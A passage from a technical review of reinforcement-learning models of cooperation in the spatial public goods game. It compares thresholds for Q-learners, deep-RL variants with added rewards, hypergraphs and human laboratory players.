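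Exploration can smooth out the onset of cooperation, but it cannot smooth out these transitions, because it produces accidental contributions equally on both colours of the checkerboard and so favours neither arrangement. However, Li and colleagues did not measure the staggered order parameter, and their clear checkerboard at $\hat r = 0.72$ covers only 900 players, so it is only an inference that the order would persist on an infinite lattice.

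If it does, and if it disappears continuously, the square-lattice magnet is the natural comparison, since it also has two equivalent ordered states. The total cooperation level does not change when the two colours swap roles, so it should behave like the magnet's energy. That energy does not jump at the transition. Its slope there grows only with the logarithm of the lattice size, so the curves for different sizes look almost the same. The steep rise in cooperation that Li and colleagues found near the second threshold, which barely depends on lattice size, could therefore accompany a true transition in the chessboard pattern.

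The two changes need not occur at the same value of $\hat r$. Cooperation is still higher on odd lattices than on even ones at some values above 0.803, which suggests that some chessboard order remains there, at least over distances comparable to the lattices used. Measuring how this difference shrinks with lattice size could show whether the order is long-ranged. If so, the difference should fall about as $1/L$, which is the share of neighbours that must match on an odd lattice. Otherwise, it should vanish much faster once the lattice is larger than the correlation length.

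The pattern might also be easier to measure than it looks in the maps. In a single round at $\hat r = 0.72$, the choices look disordered, but the staggered sum combines the choices of all 900 initiators. If choices within a round were independent, chance would move the staggered value only about 0.03 from its average of 0.22. A program could therefore record the chessboard order in every round and calculate its fluctuations and Binder cumulant without first averaging each player over a long period.

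### The cost of the tests

Li and colleagues say that learning models take so much computation that it is hard to identify phase transitions, and especially to do finite-size scaling. In one run they discard $10^{10}$ steps before measuring, which for 900 players means $4.5 \times 10^{13}$ choices. A program that handled 100 million choices per second would need about five days. On a lattice with a side of 400, the smallest that Perc and colleagues recommend near a transition, the same number of steps would take two and a half years, and slow relaxation could require even more steps.

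Starting populations from different tables is far less demanding, because it can begin on lattices with sides of 30 to 60 and the simulations can run in parallel. At the first threshold, a useful set of runs would combine several starting tables with exploration rates of 0.01, 0.005 and 0.0025. Each rate needs its own range of $\hat r$ because the threshold depends on $\varepsilon$. If the transition is continuous and exploration rounds it, the rise should begin more sharply as $\varepsilon$ falls, and the cooperation level at the threshold should move towards zero. If the transition is a jump, a gap between two cooperation levels should remain. Lower exploration would require longer runs, however, because players would encounter the rare states even less often.

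## Do other learning rules, other networks and human players show the same regimes?

The 2026 review of learning models by Zheng and colleagues mentions only one model, that of Li and colleagues, in which cooperation rises in two steps as $\hat r$ increases. Five models from 2025 and 2026 that replace the Q-table with neural networks do not reproduce the two steps, so it appears nobody has replicated the result yet. The most similar result comes from the population that mixes Q-learning with a fixed rule of conditional cooperation. It has three levels of cooperation, but they appear as the share of rule-following changes, not as $\hat r$ rises.

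### What players observe

Cooperation is lowest among self-regarding learners. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2023) found in *Synergistic effects of adaptive reward and reinforcement learning rules on cooperation* that it collapses when these learners play the ordinary public goods game.

This is to be expected if every player's state contains only its own last action, because a contribution then cannot change what the others do in the next round. It can only change their tables, and it does not favour contributors, because it adds $\hat r$ to each member's payoff whether or not that member contributed. A contribution therefore lowers the contributor's own payoff by $1-\hat r$ and brings no systematic response. When Wang and colleagues added a reward that adapts to the situation, cooperation increased considerably and was highest at a particular cost of rewarding. Because the reward changes the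 payoffs, this increase does not mean that self-regarding learners had begun to reciprocate.

The three-state learners of Zheng and colleagues sustain some cooperation knowing only which action is more common among their neighbours. They begin to cooperate at $r = 3.29$, compared with 4.59 for imitators. Just above $r = 3.29$, most players are usually in the state where free-riders are the majority. In one typical player's table, the values of contributing and free-riding in that state stayed close. Free-riding usually had the higher value, but sometimes contributing did, and the player then contributed. This happened more often at $r = 3.4$.

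This state covers both the case where no neighbour contributes and the case where one does. At $r = 3.32$, contributing earns −0.34 in the first case and 0.33 in the second. Three-state learners have a single entry for both, so they cannot learn to contribute in the second case but not the first. The ten-state learners of Li and colleagues have separate entries, which may be one reason they start to cooperate at a lower value, $r = 2.67$.

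But the two models also differ in ways unrelated to what players observe about their neighbours. Because the ten-state learners choose separately in each group, they can reciprocate in one without contributing in the other four. Their populations are also smaller, usually 900 players instead of 10,000. Zheng and colleagues report a single threshold for the ordinary game. Their lattice has an even side of 100, so a chessboard pattern would fit on it, and frustration at the edges cannot explain the lack of a second step. To find the cause, one could give the ten-state learners a single action for all their games and check which of the two steps remains.

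### The option to abstain

In a second version of the model, Zheng and colleagues let players abstain for a fixed income of 1. Contributors then appeared once $r$ reached 2.02, the lowest threshold of the three cases they compared.

Most of this reduction comes from the payoffs rather than from learning. Only participants share the pool, so a contributor whose co-players all contribute or abstain earns $r - 1$, however many of them contribute and even if none of them do. When $r$ exceeds 2, this is more than an abstainer earns. The threshold was also 2 for Szabó and Hauert's imitators, who could abstain too. Learning therefore hardly lowers the threshold when players can abstain, although it lowers it considerably in the ordinary game.

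Learning changes what happens above the threshold. Under imitation, the three strategies replace each other in turn, in waves that move across the lattice. Under learning, these waves do not appear, and free-riders never make up much more than a fifth of the population. Between $r = 2.13$ and $r = 2.50$, cooperation even falls as $r$ rises. Free-riders gradually replace contributors, while about half the players abstain throughout this range.

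Zheng and colleagues attribute the fall to uncertainty. As $r$ rises through this range, free-riding becomes more valuable than abstaining, and players waver between the two. This makes their neighbours' behaviour harder to predict, so expectations about future payoffs are less useful. In support of this, cooperation within the range was highest at an intermediate discount factor, whereas at $r = 2.05$ and $r = 2.66$ it rose steadily with the discount factor.

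### How many neighbours to observe

Learners can cooperate less when they have more information. In a prisoner's dilemma, Ku and colleagues let players observe how many of their neighbours cooperated, and varied the number of neighbours from 1 to 12 on a lattice of 2,500 players, adding the nearest ones first. Cooperation was highest with about three neighbours. On scale-free networks, where most players have few neighbours and a few hubs have very many, players with four neighbours cooperated most.

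They explain the peak as a balance between having enough information to recognise opportunities for reciprocity and having few enough states to learn about. The way players switched between actions supports this:

| Neighbours | Average run of cooperation | Average run of defection | Share of rounds in which a player switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 rounds | 20 rounds | 9% |
| 3 | 6 rounds | 15 rounds | More than with 2 |
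| 12 | 1 round | Longer than with 6 | 14% |

With one neighbour, players defected except when exploring. With twelve neighbours, they switched between cooperation and defection far more often than exploration alone would explain, but returned to defection after a single round of cooperation. Ku and colleagues conclude that the players with twelve neighbours never form a stable policy because they encounter many of their thirteen states too rarely.

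But adding neighbours also changes the game. In this model, cooperating lowers a player's average payoff by 0.1 whatever the neighbours do. With a discount factor of 0.9, a player recovers this loss in the next round if each neighbour becomes about 10 percentage points more likely to cooperate in response. The required increase doesn't depend on the number of neighbours, but one player's action is half of what a neighbour observes when everyone has two neighbours and only a twelfth when everyone has twelve. Cooperation could therefore fall in large neighbourhoods because each player has less influence, even if everyone had unlimited time to learn. To separate the two explanations, one could vary how many neighbours a player observes without changing the game.

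Among learners, hubs almost always defected, while players with few neighbours cooperated at fairly high rates. Under imitation, hubs typically cooperate and support cooperation in the rest of the network, so a network that promotes cooperation among imitators may not do so among learners.

On the square lattice, where each player has four neighbours, the public goods game has close to the best group size in this study. Q-learners in much larger groups would have many more states to learn about, and contributors might not benefit from group size as imitators do. Nobody has measured how either of the two steps depends on group size.

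### Deep reinforcement learning

Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network. In the models described here, the network takes a player's observations as input and outputs the probability that the player contributes. All players share one network, which a training algorithm adjusts after each round so that actions that led to better results become more likely. The most common algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), limits how far the probabilities can change in one update.

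Zhaoqilin Yang and co-workers have applied five versions of this approach to the public goods game on a square lattice of 40,000 players in groups of five. Each player takes the same action in all five of its games and adds up the payoffs. Without extra rewards or special training, the population switches from universal free-riding to universal contribution at about $r = 5$, where the dilemma ends. In *MAPPO-LCR* (Yang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025), for example, all 50 runs ended in free-riding at each tested value below 5 and in contribution at each value above it. At 5, an average of 42.5% of players contributed.

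These players observe their own last action, the number of contributors around them and the cooperation level of the whole population, which is more information than the ten-state learners have. Information about others is therefore not enough for cooperation below $\hat r = 1$.

One likely reason is that the shared network makes turn-taking difficult. Turn-taking works only if players respond differently to the same state, but players who share a network and observe the same state contribute with the same probability. The training is also short. Without extra rewards, a population at low $r$ often reaches universal free-riding within 100 rounds, probably before reciprocity can develop.

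### Added rewards

Four of the five models lower the threshold by changing the reward players learn from. Contributing instead of free-riding changes a player's total payoff from its five games by $r - 5$, so any extra reward for contributing lowers the break-even value of $r$ below 5.

In *MAPPO-LCR*, players receive an additional 0.75 for each contributor in their own group, including themselves. A player therefore earns an extra 0.75 by contributing, which moves the break-even point to $r = 4.25$. In the simulations, everyone free-rode at $r = 4.3$ and everyone contributed at $r = 4.4$.

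*LMFPPO-UBP* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) fines free-riders 0.5 for each contributing neighbour. If half the population contributes, a free-rider has two such neighbours on average and loses 1, so the break-even point is $r = 4$. The fine also creates a critical mass, because it is larger where contributors are common. At $r = 4.3$, contributing is the better choice once more than 35% of players do it. Over 50 runs, the switch to full cooperation happened between $r = 4.0$ and $r = 4.3$.

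The third model, in *TUC-PPO* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), combines a player's own payoff with a "team" reward. The team reward equals the payoff from the player's own group if the player contributes and zero if the player free-rides, so it also favours contributors. If the two parts have equal weight and half the population contributes, the break-even point is $r = 3.75$. Everyone contributed at $r = 3.3$ and above in the main run, and at $r = 3.6$ and above in almost all of 50 repeated runs.

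Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-GCC*, used an algorithm that researchers first developed to improve the mathematical reasoning of language models. They multiply a contributor's payoff by $1 + g(1-g)$, where $g$ is the fraction of players who contribute. The bonus is largest, at 25%, when half the population contributes, and disappears when everyone does. If contributors and free-riders are evenly mixed, they earn the same when

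$$\bigl[r(1+4g) - 5\bigr]\bigl[1 + g(1-g)\bigr] = 4gr.$$

With $g = 0.5$, the break-even point is $r = 3.57$, and Yang and colleagues report that cooperation begins at 3.6. The equation also gives the level at which cooperation should settle, because the bonus shrinks as the number of contributors grows, until free-riders earn as much as contributors. This level is 85% at $r = 3.6$ and 98% at $r = 4.6$, the same as in their simulations.

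The calculation may also explain an inconsistency in their results. The text reports cooperation above 80% from $r = 3.6$, but a table of 50 repeated runs shows an average of only 5% to 22% there. At this value, contributors can take over only if they start as at least about 49% of the population. An untrained network contributes about half the time, so small differences at the start could determine whether contributors take over.

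All four break-even points come from the payoffs of a single round, without any response from neighbours in later rounds:

| Model | Added reward | Break-even $r$ when half contribute | $r$ at which cooperation takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO-LCR | 0.75 for each contributor in a player's own group | 4.25 | 4.4 |
| LMFPPO-UBP | Fine of 0.5 for each contributing neighbour | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| TUC-PPO | Payoff from own group, for contributors only | 3.75 | 3.3 to 3.6 |
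| GRPO-GCC | Up to 25% more for contributors | 3.57 | 3.6 |

The reduced thresholds therefore result almost entirely from the added rewards. The partial cooperation in *GRPO-GCC* depends on a bonus that shrinks as cooperation spreads, so it also has a different cause than the moderate regime of Li and colleagues.

### Training at a higher synergy factor first

In *PPO-ACT*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) leave the payoffs unchanged and train the network in two stages, first for 1,000 rounds at $r = 5$ and then for 9,000 rounds at the lower value being tested. At $r = 4$, where PPO players without pre-training soon free-ride, the pre-trained population in the main run contributed fully from the second round of the second stage.

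This resembles a test for hysteresis, but the repeated runs do not suggest a normal hysteresis loop. Each of 50 runs per value of $r$ ended with either full contribution or full free-riding, and the share that ended in contribution did not rise steadily with $r$:

| $r$ in the second stage | Runs that end in full contribution (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| 3.0 | 48% to 76% |
| 3.2 | 26% to 54% |
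| 4.0 | 66% to 90% |
| 4.7 | 84% to 100% |

The first stage is a likelier explanation than incentives, which should make cooperation survive more often at 3.2 than at 3.0. At $r = 5$, contributing and free-riding earn the same, so chance largely decides which one the network learns to choose. A network that leaves this stage almost certain to contribute rarely tries free-riding, so it has little opportunity to learn that free-riding earns more. Its updates also halve in size every 1,000 rounds. Cooperation at low $r$ may therefore persist because the players have nearly stopped learning.

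### A smooth curve for Q-learners

The same researchers also ran Q-learning on this lattice for comparison, and their results seem to contradict the two steps. Cooperation rose gradually, from about 30% at $r = 3$ to about 42% at $r = 4$ and 55% at $r = 5$, with no jump near $r = 2.67$ or $r = 4.0$.

But this curve is poor evidence against Li and colleagues' result. Cooperation stayed below 60% even at $r = 6$, where contributing earns a player 1 more per round than free-riding, whatever the others do. Learners who had tried both actions enough would contribute nearly all the time. The low level suggests that the learners in these runs had not finished learning or chose at random very often. The runs that Yang and colleagues plot over time lasted about 10,000 rounds, a tiny fraction of the length of Li and colleagues' runs.

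### Irregular hypergraphs

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Can Be a Double-Edged Sword for Cooperation on Higher-Order Networks*, studied scale-free random hypergraphs, where some players belong to many more groups than others. Some players imitated others under the Fermi rule, and the rest used reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learners reduced cooperation when the dilemma was weak but increased it when the dilemma was strong.

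This is broadly what one would expect from the square lattice. At low $\hat r$, where imitators free-ride, learners can still reciprocate. At high $\hat r$, imitators can reach full cooperation and stay there, while learners keep exploring and some may still free-ride. The agreement supports the idea that learning lets cooperation begin under harsher conditions, but it does not establish that cooperation rises in two steps.

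Xu and colleagues also found more cooperation in smaller groups. This is unsurprising if $r$ is the same for all group sizes, because each member of a smaller group gets back a larger share of its own contribution. Szolnoki and Perc found that large groups help imitators, but they measured the threshold as $\hat r$, so the two results need not conflict.

On a hypergraph with groups of several sizes, the first step might not be visible at all. The formula of Li and colleagues, adjusted for the number of other members, gives these thresholds with their usual settings:

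| Group size | $\hat r$ at the first threshold | $r$ at the first threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.529 | 1.59 |
| 5 | 0.531 | 2.66 |
| 10 | 0.538 | 5.38 |

The threshold hardly changes when expressed as $\hat r$, but more than triples when expressed as $r$. If one value of $r$ applied to all groups, small groups would begin to cooperate at a much lower $r than large ones, and total cooperation could rise gradually even if each group size had a sharp threshold. The formula is untested for other group sizes, and players who use one table for groups of different sizes might apply habits learned in one size to another. A good first test would be a random hypergraph in which every group has five members and every player belongs to five groups. This would remove the lattice, and with it the regular chessboard, without changing the game.

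The review by Zheng and colleagues describes two other hypergraph models that add mechanisms. In one, players use Q-learning to decide whether to take part and imitation to decide how to act. In the other, reputation promotes cooperation. Neither model isolates the effect of learning in the ordinary game.

### Human players

Economists who run the public goods game in the laboratory call $\hat r$ the marginal per capita return. People generally contribute more when it is higher. They also contribute substantial amounts when a selfish player would give nothing, although contributions tend to decline as the game is repeated. Contributions would increase with $\hat r$ along either a smooth curve or a steep step, so a general increase does not establish a threshold. An experimenter would need many closely spaced values of $\hat r$ to tell the two apart, and groups that play long enough for behaviour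 to settle.

People differ somewhat from both kinds of simulated player. According to the review by Zheng and colleagues, imitation could account for only about 62% of strategy choices in a 2010 experiment. In more recent experiments, people often responded to what others did rather than to what others earned. This conflicts with the Fermi rule and is closer to how a Q-learner behaves when its state is the number of contributors.

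Many people are conditional cooperators, who contribute more when others do. Ku and colleagues found that their Q-learners were also more likely to cooperate when a larger share of their neighbours had done so. Among people on a grid, this tendency would make neighbours more alike, which works against a chessboard pattern. It could still support the first step, because responding to a single contribution is enough to start reciprocity.

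Some evidence suggests that people care about future rounds, as the threshold formula requires. In experiments with the trust game, where one player decides whether to hand money to another who may return part of it, experienced participants trusted each other much less when they knew which round would be the last. Zheng and colleagues cite this as support for models with a large discount factor. The experiments show that expected future payoffs influence people, but not that people learn the value of those payoffs by updating something like a Q-table.

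According to the review, behavioural experiments have not yet sufficiently tested the basic principles of these learning models directly, and other models of limited rationality might reproduce the same behaviour. Finding a steep rise in human contributions near $\hat r = 0.53$ would not by itself show that Q-learning is the cause.

A more specific test would vary how much the future matters. If a game continues after each round with probability 0.9, a player who wants the highest expected total should weight the next round by 0.9, as a learner with $\gamma = 0.9$ does. Without exploration, the threshold formula predicts a rise in cooperation near $\hat r = 0.53$ for this game and near 0.59 for a continuation probability of 0.7. Observing this shift would be better evidence for the model's kind of reciprocity than observing a rise at a single value, although other forward-looking rules could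 predict the same shift.

The chessboard pattern might be easier to look for in people than the threshold. In an experiment, 36 people could play for 50 rounds on a six-by-six grid with joined edges, choosing separately in each group as the learners do. If they formed a single chessboard as strong as the clearest one in Li and colleagues' simulations, the staggered order parameter for the games they initiate would be about 0.22. Chance variation would be only about 0.02 if all choices were independent. Choices by the same person are not independent, so the real uncertainty would be larger, but 36 players would still be enough to measure the pattern if it formed. People might need many more than 50 rounds to form it.
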